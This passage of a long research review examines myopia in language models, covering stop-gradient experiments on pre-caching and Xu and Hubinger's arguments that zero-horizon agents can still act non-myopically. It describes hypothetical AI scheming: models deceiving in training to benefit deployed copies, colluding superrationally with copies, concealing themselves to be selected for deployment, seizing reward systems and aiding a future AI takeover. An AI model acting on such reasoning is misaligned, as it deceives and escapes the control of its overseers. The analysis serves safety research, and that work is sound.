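If f has room for only one flip, myopic training makes it pass on a, while ordinary training makes it pass on b. Ordinary training makes the first prediction worse by 0.36 and the second better by 0.69. If f has room for both flips, both kinds of training make it pass on both, and neither prediction has to get worse.

When f passes on only b, g₁ assigns 50% to each value of z₁, which is correct without information about a. The scoring rule makes the model report accurate probabilities given what it has computed, but it doesn't determine what the model should compute. The objection is correct about the ideal output, and it would be decisive if networks had the capacity to compute everything relevant at every position. I think the capacity reply is right, but it turns janus's claim into an empirical one about how much a model sacrifices, and the answer could be close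 to zero.

A model that prepares for later text may also waste computation, because the later text may not use what it prepared. A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* compares this preparation to speculative execution, in which a processor does work before knowing whether the program will need it.

### Why fixed text gives no reason to steer

Limited capacity can lead a model to prepare for later tokens, but it gives the model no reason to steer towards easy text, the way the imaginary model that favoured tigers did. In pretraining, steering makes the model's predictions worse and brings no benefit.

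Suppose a text is equally likely to continue with a familiar legal notice or with a page of random digits. A model that assigns 50% to each has an expected loss of 0.693 at that point. If it shifts to 60% for the legal notice, the expected loss rises to 0.714. The shift does not reduce the loss on later tokens, because half of the training texts still continue with the digits.

The gradient leads to the same conclusion. Gradients from later losses flow through attention to earlier hidden states, but not through the probabilities the model gave at earlier positions, because training puts the text's own tokens into the context. In Oesterheld's model, feeding the prediction of g₁ into g₂ during training would let gradients flow through that prediction too. Training could then shape the shared part f so that g₁ outputs something useful to g₂, unless the developers used a stop-gradient to prevent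 this.

### How scarce the shared computation is

Janus cites ROME, a study of how language models store and recall facts, as evidence that models prepare for later words. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". This is suggestive, but the location could also help a little with the next word, since some texts continue "in Paris". Circuit sharing could also explain the retrieval, if the same weights retrieve facts wherever a name appears. Neither explanation requires the model to give up accuracy on the next word.

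A more direct test is to train the same networks with and without the cross-position gradient. Janus and others did this informally at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They trained four ordinary transformers and four with stop-gradients in the attention layers, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used the same training data for all the models and tuned the training settings separately for each architecture, so poor settings are a less likely explanation for any difference. At 117 million parameters, the myopic model did only slightly worse than the ordinary one, but the gap grew with model size.

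The team published no numbers. Janus describes the experiments as preliminary, says the team moved on to other work, and asks readers not to treat the result as strong evidence. Wu and colleagues later measured the same kind of difference and found that it grew with scale.

This growth may be compatible with the capacity reply, even though larger models should suffer less from the conflict if it comes from limited capacity. A position with unlimited computation could work everything out again from the raw tokens, so in the limit myopic training should not hurt performance. But real models are far from that limit, and a larger network may be able to prepare more information that is useful at later positions.

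Wu and colleagues split the effect of myopic training on loss into the improvement in the present prediction when the computation ignores the future and the harm to later predictions. The net increase in loss therefore doesn't measure how much an ordinary model sacrifices on the next token. If preparation adds 0.10 to the present loss and takes 0.15 off later losses, removing it raises the total by 0.05. If preparation adds nothing to the present loss and takes 0.20 off later losses, removing it raises the total by 0.20, even though the model sacrificed no accuracy on the next token. The Conjecture runs therefore support the claim that preparation becomes more valuable in larger models, but they can't show that larger models neglect the next token more.

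In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of an actual conflict. Like Wu and colleagues, they divide the gradient into a part that serves the present prediction and a part that prepares hidden states for later positions. They suspected that the two jobs interfere when one hidden state does both, so they built a transformer that separates them. An extra slot after each text token makes the prediction. Later positions can always read the slots that hold text tokens, but they can read a prediction slot only while it is among the most recent 64.

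Monea and colleagues trained this design and a standard one at five sizes, from 53 million to 1.678 billion parameters. With the same training text, the separated design had the lower loss at every size, and its advantage grew from 0.042 to 0.068. But the extra slots also roughly double the computation during training, so the separation may not explain the whole advantage. To check, they built a control with the same extra slots and the same computation, in which a single slot both makes the prediction and stores the information for later. The separated design still had a lower loss than the control, by about 0.02.

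That difference of 0.02 barely changes from the smallest model to the largest, so nearly all the growth in the overall advantage comes from the extra computation. The comparison suggests that the conflict is real at each size, but provides no evidence that it gets worse as models grow. Most of the figures come from single training runs, but when the team repeated the comparison three times at 131 million parameters, with less training text, the separated design beat the control by a similar 0.015.

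Separating the slots that hold the text from the slots that make predictions didn't make the models more myopic overall, because training led them to use the text slots to prepare more for later predictions. Monea and colleagues measured the gradients and found that the text slots received a stronger signal from later losses, relative to the signal from the present loss, than positions in the standard transformer did, while the prediction slots received a weaker one.

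The result doesn't show whether sharing a hidden state in a standard transformer makes the present prediction worse, as janus expects, or mainly degrades the information left for later positions. Monea and colleagues trained on a single collection of educational web pages, and they leave open how the harm from sharing depends on a network's capacity, depth and data.

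## The case that a zero time horizon does not guarantee myopic behaviour

Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger argue in *Open Problems with Myopia* that an agent with a discount factor of exactly zero, which makes no trade-offs between present and later predictions, could still act as though it cared about the future. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, Janus accepts that a language model that places no value on later predictions may still have non-myopic incentives.

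Xu and Hubinger use the button described earlier, which pays +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next, and assume that the agent's objective is exactly the reward the environment gives. A myopic agent with this objective should press the button every time. Not pressing stands in for deception, so they want agents that reliably press.

One commenter found the set-up strange because reinforcement learning normally treats episodes as independent. Hubinger replied that the example breaks this independence on purpose, to expose regard for the future that would otherwise stay hidden. He pointed to a test in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), where a system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past and future selves. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate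 than if both defect.

### Similar agents all refrain

If every agent presses, each one after the first gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9. If every agent refrains, each gets 0. Every agent after the first is therefore better off by 9 when all refrain, which is the "+9" in the essay.

Xu and Hubinger first imagine a deal between time steps in which each agent refrains if and only if its predecessor refrained. The agents don't need to communicate, because each knows that its predecessor reasoned in much the same way. An agent that decides to refrain can therefore be fairly confident that its predecessor did too, while one that decides to press should expect to have inherited the penalty. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. It fits evidential decision theory (EDT), which rates an act by the outcome an agent should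 expect on learning that it had taken that act. Under causal decision theory, pressing is always worth exactly 1 more than refraining, because the predecessor has already chosen.

The agents don't have to be close copies. Let a be the probability that the predecessor pressed, given that this agent presses, and b the same probability given that it refrains:

value of pressing = 1 − 10a

value of refraining = −10b

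Refraining is the better choice whenever a − b is greater than 0.1. Because the penalty is so large, this requires only a weak correlation between the agent's choice and its predecessor's. An agent that expects its predecessor to have made the same choice with a probability of 0.55 is at this threshold.

The agent must also be unsure of its place in the line. The first agent has no predecessor and loses nothing by pressing. If the second agent knows it is second, it can work out that the first one pressed, so refraining gains it nothing and it presses as well. The same reasoning applies to each later agent. Xu and Hubinger's argument therefore requires only that each agent thinks it probably has predecessors.

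Applying the argument to deception requires specifying what the agents would be trading. One candidate is continued existence, since a model that fails to deceive may receive a large update that changes it. Another is deployment, which is unlikely for any one agent but might be worth a great deal to it. The agents in the button example want training reward, so both candidates already assume a different goal.

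Language models do reason superrationally when a prompt gives them reason to. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and gave them a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change occurring by a score of 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of runs at a score of 80%, but went back to defecting at higher scores.

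The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons given, and found that the player's own payoff was an important consideration throughout, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the traces. The models also needed little evidence of similarity. Three of them cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. These results don't test the button, because both players move at the same time and the payoffs are only numbers in a prompt, but they do show that agents can cooperate for selfish reasons with players they cannot influence, which a causal agent would refuse to do.

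### Not knowing which agent one is

In the next example, pressing lowers the payoff of every agent after step 1,000 by 10, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. If it assigns probability p to being past step 1,000, its expected payoff from pressing is 1 − 10p. It therefore presses only if p is below 10%. For example, the expected payoff is +0.5 at p = 0.05 and −1 at p = 0.2. Xu and Hubinger call the agent's situation anthropic uncertainty, meaning that it is unsure which of several possible observers it is.

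The example does not require an unusual decision theory. An agent past step 1,000 receives a penalty for its own press, so a causal agent refrains as readily as an evidential one. If the agent were penalised only for earlier agents' presses, its own press would bring it no penalty, and the example would again depend on superrationality.

In Xu and Hubinger's second example, Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma, but there is a 50% chance that their moves are swapped before the payoffs are calculated. The table shows Alice's payoffs.

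| Alice intends | Bob intends | Without a swap | With a 50% chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | 0.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 2 | 0.5 |
| Defect | Defect | −1 | −1 |

Without a swap, the payoffs are not quite those of the usual prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone cooperator would get less than −1. Defecting gains Alice 1 if Bob cooperates, but if Bob defects she gets −1 either way, so defection is only weakly dominant. Mutual defection is therefore not the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing alone). It is also an equilibrium for one player to cooperate while the other defects.

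The conclusion still holds after the correction. With −2 for a lone cooperator, the two mixed outcomes average 0 after the swap, and cooperating is still better whatever Bob does. The essay concludes only that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but its own numbers support a stronger result. Cooperation is strictly dominant, by 1 to 0.5 if Bob cooperates and by 0.5 to −1 if he defects. A much harsher penalty would weaken this result. At −5 for a lone cooperator, the mixed outcomes average −1.5, and mutual defection remains a second equilibrium.

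Xu and Hubinger then suggest that a model unsure whether it is in training or deployment might deceive because the expected benefit exceeds the loss. This argument needs an assumption that the button example didn't. Suppose that deceiving in training makes a model 1 unit worse off and helps only the copies that developers later deploy. A deployed copy benefits from what earlier copies did, but nothing it does now can add to that benefit. Uncertainty therefore gives a model no reason to deceive unless it also treats its present choice as evidence about the earlier copies' choices, as a superrational agent does.

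### Deferring to a past self

The third failure comes from a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes a reliable predictor that tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $1. On heads, it pays the agent $10, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = $4.50. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses a dollar, so a causal agent refuses. An agent using updateless decision theory pays, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned how the coin had landed.

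Xu and Hubinger's version has two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the agent +1. DEFERENCE gives the agent -1 and the previous episode's agent +10. The agent might press STOP, reasoning that it already exists whichever button it presses. But it might be a simulation that its past self is running to decide whether to let it exist, in which case pressing DEFERENCE raises its chance of existing.

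Reward alone doesn't quite give an agent this motive. An agent that defers and gets nothing back ends up with −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by never running. Deferring is still worthwhile if the agent values existence for its own sake, or if its successor also defers, since the agent then gets 10 − 1 = 9. The second case requires the same confidence in similar agents as the first failure did.

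Xu and Hubinger concede that one agent may rarely simulate another in full, but they think an agent could often reason about what its successor will do without simulating it. They worry that a deployed model could reason about whether it would exist if it didn't defer to earlier versions of itself, and then keep serving those versions' aims because it gives up little by doing so.

### A short horizon with the wrong goal

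The last failure does not require the agent to hold a strange belief. A time horizon limits how far ahead an agent looks but does not determine its goal, so an agent could myopically pursue the goal "do not press the button" and behave just like a patient agent.

This generalises to any behaviour. Take any sequence of actions a₁, a₂, a₃, …, and let the agent's utility at step t be 1 if it does aₜ and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises its utility one step at a time will reproduce the whole sequence, even if the sequence is a million steps of good conduct followed by a betrayal. So we can't rule out any behaviour just by knowing that an agent is myopic.

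Xu and Hubinger doubt that this matters much in practice. The dangerous goal they have in mind is "do well at SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters). They think this goal is more complicated than most training objectives, and they don't see how training could reach it through small changes that each improve performance.

More recent work weakens that doubt. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, argues that wanting reward is a simple goal that applies in every training context, and reports signs of something like it in current models. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models which seek reward mostly try to please the grader as an end in itself. That is close to both the reward-maximiser that the essay assumes and the goal it dismisses.

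Redwood Research also describes a related goal that would defeat the button test. A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the model that developers select and use, and will give up reward to be chosen. Suppose developers honestly offer a model control of its own reward in a sealed environment. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should set the reward to its maximum, at least if it believes the offer. An influence-seeker should decline, because accepting might get it replaced. It conceals itself much as a patient schemer would, even though it need only look ahead to the next selection decision.

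### A deliberately limited decision theory

Xu and Hubinger think most of these problems arise because the agent is "too smart", so they call for a "dumb" decision theory, which LCDT later tried to supply. They distinguish the myopia such a theory would provide from a zero time horizon. They list five requirements for it and say how causal decision theory fares on each.

| An agent with the limited theory | Does causal decision theory comply? |
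|---|---|
| always defects against copies of itself, and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem | Yes |
| tries to cheat on deals with agents it can't influence, and can't bind itself in advance | Yes |
| never reasons about anthropic uncertainty | Perhaps |
| never accepts a counterfactual mugging | Yes |
| never turns itself into, or creates, an agent without the limited theory | No |

Newcomb's problem shows why causal decision theory fails the last requirement. In Casper's version, one box holds $1,000, and a second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor with access to the agent's source code foresaw that the agent would take only that box. A causal agent takes both boxes, because their contents are already fixed, and leaves with $1,000. But if it learns of the game before the predictor reads its code, it can cause the million to be there by rewriting itself to take only the second box, so by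 its own standards it should stop being a causal agent.

A zero horizon might partly close this gap, since an agent that ignores later rewards has no reason to rewrite itself for the sake of a later game, but it would also have no reason to avoid being rewritten. Redwood Research expects that if a mostly myopic AI also has a small long-term goal, that goal is somewhat likely to become dominant as the AI reflects, because goals such as "maximise current reward" give the AI little reason to preserve them.

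The requirement about anthropic uncertainty drew the sharpest objection. A commenter pointed out that an agent can be certain about who it is and still be certain that it is in a simulation. Developers would need to give the agent the much more specific belief that humans made it and that no other intelligence arranged the humans. The commenter doubted that anyone can shape an AI's beliefs so precisely, and guessed that building such an agent would be about as hard as aligning one. The essay cites a design that plans with only the most probable model of the world, but this doesn't help if that model describes a simulation.

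An agent's behaviour can also depend on its overseer's decision theory. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that maximises a score that an overseer bases on expected utility. The agent is guided by both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate expected utility, and which of them describes its behaviour depends on the situation. Giving the agent a limited decision theory may therefore not be enough to keep it myopic if the overseer scores actions with a more sophisticated one.

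Xu and Hubinger also suggest decoupling approval from action. A myopic agent that wants approval has an incentive to tamper with the overseer who gives it. Under decoupling, the overseer would judge an action from a state of mind that the action hasn't influenced. Decoupling can't be complete, because the overseer has to learn something about an action to judge it. If an agent plans a novel full of pro-AI propaganda, the overseer can't predict its effects without reading the text, which may persuade her. If she rejects whatever she can't assess, she will restrict the agent to actions with simple and immediate benefits.

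### What training rewards

Policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, strengthens an action according to the rewards that follow it. A commenter on the essay later argued that such training pushes reward-seeking models to defect in prisoner's dilemmas and to refuse counterfactual muggings. If the commenter is right, the limited decision theory may not need to be designed, because ordinary training would produce much of it.

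The button shows how this works. Suppose that a model presses with probability p at each step, independently of what it did before. Its predecessor then pressed with probability p whatever the model does now:

average reward after pressing = 1 − 10p

average reward after refraining = −10p

average reward of the policy as a whole = −9p

Pressing scores exactly 1 more than refraining at every value of p, so training that compares actions raises p until the model always presses. The model then scores −9 per step, although the best policy overall, never pressing (p = 0), would score 0.

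Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, prove a related result for value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner explores enough and settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best one available given that the policy is in force. In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5, yet the learner can only settle on taking both. In a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy, it can only settle on a Nash equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma means defection.

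The outcome depends on what the predictor predicts. Bell and colleagues have it predict the policy, meaning the probabilities from which the agent draws its actions. They note that if it predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary one, in which taking one box is reliably followed by more money and a learner will learn to do it. Casper has this kind of case in mind when he says that a learner which sees only its actual results will come to behave evidentially, while one that also compares them with what it would have received otherwise will behave causally. The button case depends on whether an agent and its predecessor only share a policy or also make the same individual choices, as two deterministic copies with identical inputs might.

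Limited exploration can also prevent a zero time horizon from producing myopic behaviour. Bell and colleagues show that without enough exploration, any policy that always takes the same action, including taking one box, can satisfy the weaker condition that remains. A language model that already follows superrational arguments when reinforcement learning begins might always refrain, so training would never sample the press it is supposed to reinforce.

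The commenter recognises that selection between whole models would have the opposite effect. Suppose developers train many models, let each play only against its own earlier and later selves, and keep the highest scorers. Models that refrain score 0 per step and models that press score −9, so the developers keep the ones that refrain. A learner can also evaluate whole policies internally. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent of this type that, given full information about the rewards, consistently found the best policy in Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor.

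Experiments give the commenter some support. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early attempts to train small networks on social dilemmas with plain multi-agent reinforcement learning produced greedy strategies that left the players worse off. The cooperation that Kundu and colleagues observed points the other way, since their models' training had not removed superrational reasoning from most of them. But the commenter predicts defection only in models trained in sufficiently similar multi-agent environments, and there is no sign that these models were.

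Even a successful push towards defection might give fragile protection. Redwood Research considers whether actions that each seek only their own reward could collude to seize control of the reward system. Those that gain control have no selfish reason to reward the ones that helped them. This is the problem of Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveller who promises to pay a driver for a lift but has no reason to pay once he is safe. In theory, reinforcement learning selects for agents that don't pay, so nobody should offer the lift. But keeping the promise would require almost no sacrifice from whoever controls the rewards, and a slight regard for the other actions, or a habit of honouring good bargains, would be enough to make it credible.

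### Distant incentives

The commenter makes an exception for anthropic uncertainty. Others did the same in 2026, when discussion turned to what the title of a February post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, calls "distant incentives". In January, Redwood Research had mentioned two such incentives, labelling both speculative. In the first, an AI expects that future AIs will take power and reward it retroactively for having helped. The AI must care somewhat about the future for this to work, since the reward arrives later. In the second, which Redwood Research takes from Joe Carlsmith, a myopic AI believes it is already in a simulation run by a future AI that rewards it for working towards a takeover.

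The simulation case works even at a zero horizon, because the agent expects its reward within the present episode. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it is in such a simulation, and helping would increase its reward by 1,000 there but reduce it by 1 everywhere else, then the expected gain from helping is 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about 9. These figures are arbitrary, but the calculation doesn't include a discount factor, so lowering the discount factor can't change the result, although capping how much reward the agent can value would.

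Casper proposes using the same belief for safety. An AI that thinks human simulators will switch it off for misbehaving has a reason to behave well, even if it could disable any real off-switch. He notes that the belief would weaken over time if no simulator ever intervened. The belief's effect on the AI's behaviour depends entirely on who the AI imagines is running the simulation, and developers have no obvious way to determine that.

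Training gives them little help here. With the button, an agent that reasons superrationally gets less reward than one that presses, so training can correct it. An agent that believes in simulators can collect full reward throughout training, because whatever it thinks the simulators want, it may expect them to reward the same behaviour that training does. The commenter therefore expects the selection pressure against such beliefs to be weak or absent. Redwood Research suggests a possible counterweight, which is that training may favour models that always act as though they were in ordinary training, whatever the evidence, because a model that wrongly concludes it has been deployed may put in less effort and lose reward. A model with that habit would look for the most likely way its situation could be training of the kind it has known, and this would rarely be a simulation by a future AI.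 But the pressure towards the habit may also be weak if the model is never as sure during training that it has been deployed as it will be after deployment.

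## How much of a model's computation serves later tokens

The hidden state at one position often contains information about words several positions later, which researchers can partly read out with simple statistical tools, but this doesn't establish that the network computed the information for later use. If a model guesses "orangutan" in order to choose "an", the guess is a breadcrumb, meaning information computed for the current prediction that also happens to be useful later. If the model retrieves what orangutans eat while predicting an easy comma, it is pre-caching, because that information doesn't help predict the comma. Wu and colleagues test these competing explanations by training models that have no incentive to pre-cache and measuring how much worse they predict.

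### The myopia gap and the local myopia bonus

Suppose again that the network has separate parameters at every position, and let ℓᵢ(θ₁, …, θᵢ) be the expected loss at position i. Wu and colleagues call such a network myopic if each position's parameters are the best ones for its own loss, taking the earlier positions as given:

θ̃ᵢ minimises ℓᵢ(θ̃₁, …, θ̃ᵢ₋₁, θᵢ), for every i

A real transformer uses the same θ everywhere, which complicates the definition. Choosing θ to minimise the sum of ℓᵢ(θ, …, θ) would just be ordinary training, because a change to θ also changes what the earlier positions pass on. So the definition holds the past fixed and varies only the computation at the present position:

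θ̃ minimises Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over all θ

This has the form of a Nash equilibrium. Given how the network handles earlier positions, no other way of handling the present one would lower the present losses. If ℓ is the sum of the losses at all positions, then

myopia gap = (lowest ℓ of any myopic model) − (lowest ℓ of any model)

The gap can't be negative, and it belongs to an architecture and a body of text together. If it is zero, a network of that design could predict that text equally well without pre-caching, but a particular trained network might pre-cache anyway. For a particular network with parameters θ*, there is a second measure:

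local myopia bonus = max over θ of Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ)]

To measure how much accuracy a network gives up on its present prediction, one keeps the hidden states it computed at earlier positions and replaces its computation at the present position with the one that predicts best there. Any improvement is the accuracy that the original network gave up.

The second measure is needed because the gap is the sum of two opposing effects. Wu and colleagues call the improvement in present predictions the myopia bonus, which they count as a negative number, and the harm to later predictions the myopia malus. If the two nearly cancel, the gap is small even if the ordinary model uses much of its computation to prepare for later tokens.

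The earlier example with two coin flips can be adjusted to show this. The shared part f has room for only one of the flips a and b, and z₁ equals a with probability 0.9, but z₂ now equals b with probability 0.91 instead of 1.

| f passes on | Loss on z₁ | Loss on z₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| only a (myopic training) | 0.325 | 0.693 | 1.018 |
| only b (ordinary training) | 0.693 | 0.303 | 0.996 |

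The bonus is about −0.37 and the malus about 0.39, so the gap is only 0.02, even though ordinary training has given all of f's capacity to the later prediction. The ordinary model's local myopia bonus would be 0.37, which would reveal the sacrifice.

Wu and colleagues report the local bonus because estimating it takes one training run, while the full bonus would take a separate run for every position. But the local bonus can miss preparation for later tokens, because a network with spare capacity can prepare for them without predicting the current token any worse. Its local bonus is then zero however much it prepares. A gap well above the local bonus suggests useful preparation of this kind.

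### Cutting the signal inside attention

To train a myopic model, the program has to remove the cross-position gradient and change nothing else. In ordinary attention, position i computes a query qᵢ from its hidden state, and every position j it can see supplies a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The output at i is an average of the values, with weights proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ). Myopic attention adds a few steps in every layer:

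1. The program copies the hidden states and detaches the copies, which means that training will treat them as fixed numbers.
2. It multiplies the copies by the usual weight matrices W_K and W_V to get keys k̃ⱼ and values ṽⱼ.
3. Position i uses its original key and value for itself, and the ones made from copies for all earlier positions:

   yᵢ = [exp(qᵢ·kᵢ) vᵢ + Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·k̃ⱼ) ṽⱼ] / Zᵢ, where j runs over earlier positions and Zᵢ is the sum of the exponentials

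4. When training works backwards from the loss at position i, it adjusts the computation at i and stops at the copies.

The copies hold the same numbers as the originals, so the output yᵢ is exactly what ordinary attention would give. A myopically trained model therefore has the same architecture as an ordinary one and reads the past just as freely. Only the adjustments during training differ. (Under conditions that a later section examines, Wu and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a model that is myopic by their definition.)

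Because the first two steps come in this order, the loss at position i still trains W_K and W_V. Detaching the keys and values themselves would stop that training too.

The same mechanism yields two other models. In the first, the earlier hidden states come from an ordinary model that has already been trained and frozen, and training the rest of the network gives an estimate of the local myopia bonus. In the second, the earlier keys and values are replaced with zeros, so each position can use only its own token. Wu and colleagues call this second model a transformer bigram and use it to measure how much earlier tokens improve prediction in total.

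### Tasks that reward preparation

They first built an artificial task in which a model has to pre-cache to do well. At each of 64 positions the model receives a random number xₙ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a switch zₙ that is on with probability p. It has to output

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if the switch is on

yₙ = xₙ if the switch is off

A two-layer network can solve this easily by computing the sines in advance. In the first layer, each position n computes sin(10xₙ) from its own number xₙ. In the second, each position whose switch is on adds the sines from the previous ten positions. The first step is pre-caching because the answer at position n never uses sin(10xₙ). A network that doesn't pre-cache has to compute all ten sines from the raw numbers within a single layer, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

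The lower the probability p, the more speculative the preparation, because a sine is useful only if the switch is on at one of the next ten positions. At p = 0.01, the chance that the switch is off at all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

Wu and colleagues trained two-layer models on 30 million sequences for each value of p. The losses below are Huber losses (a measure of error that gives large errors less weight than squaring does) divided by p. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26.

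| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models nearly solve the task, while the myopic ones do little or no better than answering zero. To check how the ordinary models do this, Wu and colleagues fitted linear probes, simple regressions that predict a chosen quantity from the hidden states. The function sin(10x) oscillates so quickly that it has almost no correlation with x, so a linear probe can predict the sine only if the model has already computed it. After the first layer, the probes could predict the sine of the current number but not the sines of earlier numbers. After the second, they could predict the earlier sines too, and the ten sines that make up the answer all lay along a single direction, as one would expect if the network stores their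 sum there.

A model trained at p = 0.01 thus computes every sine, although about nine in ten go unused. This probably worsens its current predictions very little, since its current task is almost always to copy a number it has just received. The experiment shows that training teaches a network to prepare when this improves later predictions, but it leaves open whether networks also learn to do so when it makes their current predictions worse.

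In *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’* (2024), a reader asked one of the paper's authors whether the myopic models only needed more training. The author thought a sudden late improvement unlikely but couldn't exclude it, because the ordinary model had reached a loss near zero early in the run, while the myopic one stayed at its initial loss throughout.

Multiplication is a less contrived case. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 10 million products of numbers with up to eight digits. They wrote the digits in reverse order and padded short numbers with zeros, so that 73, padded to four places, becomes "3 7 0 0". An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. When the first number had at most three digits, both the ordinary and the myopic model were nearly perfect. With four digits in the first number and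 eight in the second, the ordinary model got 99% right and the myopic model 26%. With eight digits in both numbers, both models got essentially none right. The gap appears on problems of intermediate difficulty, which a model can solve by preparing for later tokens but often can't solve otherwise.

After the last real digit, the next token is almost certainly another padding zero, so predicting it takes little computation. An ordinary model could use these positions to work on the product, but training doesn't reward a myopic model for doing so. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained both kinds on numbers of up to five digits, once with padding to five places and once with padding to ten. With the longer padding, the ordinary model improved and got 99% of the five-digit products right, while the myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5%.

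The suggested explanation for the myopic model's decline is that a longer input makes it harder for attention to find the relevant digits, so the decline isn't itself evidence of missing preparation. The ordinary model presumably faced the same difficulty and still gained from the extra zeros, which makes its improvement stronger evidence of preparation.

### GPT-2 on ordinary text

Preparing for later tokens could help much less in ordinary language than in arithmetic. To measure this, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a dataset made for search engine research, and cut each passage off at 64 tokens.

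| Model | What it can use from earlier positions | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | hidden states that training adjusts for later use | 3.28 |
| Myopic | hidden states that training adjusts only for their own predictions | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | hidden states of the finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| Transformer bigram | nothing | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12 and the local myopia bonus is 0.02. With access to the past, the ordinary model's loss is 2.05 lower than the bigram model's, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 of that improvement, or about 94%. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models get from earlier positions, and that such models don't deliberately prepare for the future to a significant extent.

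The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but "significant" depends on the comparison, and the bigram model is a very weak baseline. A gap of 0.12 means that the myopic model gives the true token about 11% less probability on a geometric average. The standard transformers that Monea and colleagues trained on educational web pages improved by 0.21 when they grew from 131 million to 379 million parameters. Losing the cross-position gradient may therefore hurt a small model about half as much as nearly tripling its size would help, but the text and training differed, so this comparison is only rough.

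The small local bonus is better evidence against a large trade-off. If it is a fair stand-in for the full bonus, preparing for later tokens worsens GPT-2's prediction of the current token by about 0.02 per token and reduces later losses by about 0.14. By these figures, the sacrifice janus predicted exists but is small. It is about the same size as the advantage Monea and colleagues got from giving prediction and preparation separate slots, though they used a different design and different text.

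The true bonus could be larger than 0.02, because it is defined by the best possible replacement at the present position, and a single training run finds only a good one. Wu and colleagues also report one loss for each model without estimating how much it would vary between runs, which matters for a difference this small.

Wu and colleagues ran the ordinary and myopic models over a 100,000-token sample from PG-19, a collection of books. The overall loss was 4.67 for the ordinary model and 4.77 for the myopic one, but the losses at individual positions show the trade-off more clearly. The bonus appeared at the beginning of a sequence, where the myopic model predicted better. There it can use all its computation for the next token, while the ordinary model is already computing information for later tokens and has little from earlier ones to draw on. The malus appeared as the sequence went on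 and the myopic model quickly fell behind.

It also suggests that 64 tokens is too short for a fair estimate. The early positions, where myopia helps or does little harm, make up a larger share of a short text than of a long one. When training cuts a document off after a few sentences, the estimate also misses any information that a model would prepare on the first page for use on the third. Monea and colleagues trained with contexts of 4,096 tokens and measured how strongly the loss at one position adjusts computation up to 512 positions earlier, a distance the GPT-2 experiment could not test.

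The GPT-2 models were also trained on little data, at most 294 million tokens. That is about 2.4 tokens per parameter, while a common rule for efficient training recommends about 20. Circuits that span several positions may take longer to develop than direct ones, so a longer run could widen the gap.

A reviewer of *Distillation of 'Do language models plan for future tokens'* asked whether giving both models the same amount of training was unfair to the myopic one. The author who replied said it wasn't clear how to quantify such a disadvantage, but that any unfairness should only make the gap between them look too large, which strengthens the case that GPT-2 pre-caches little.

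### Larger models

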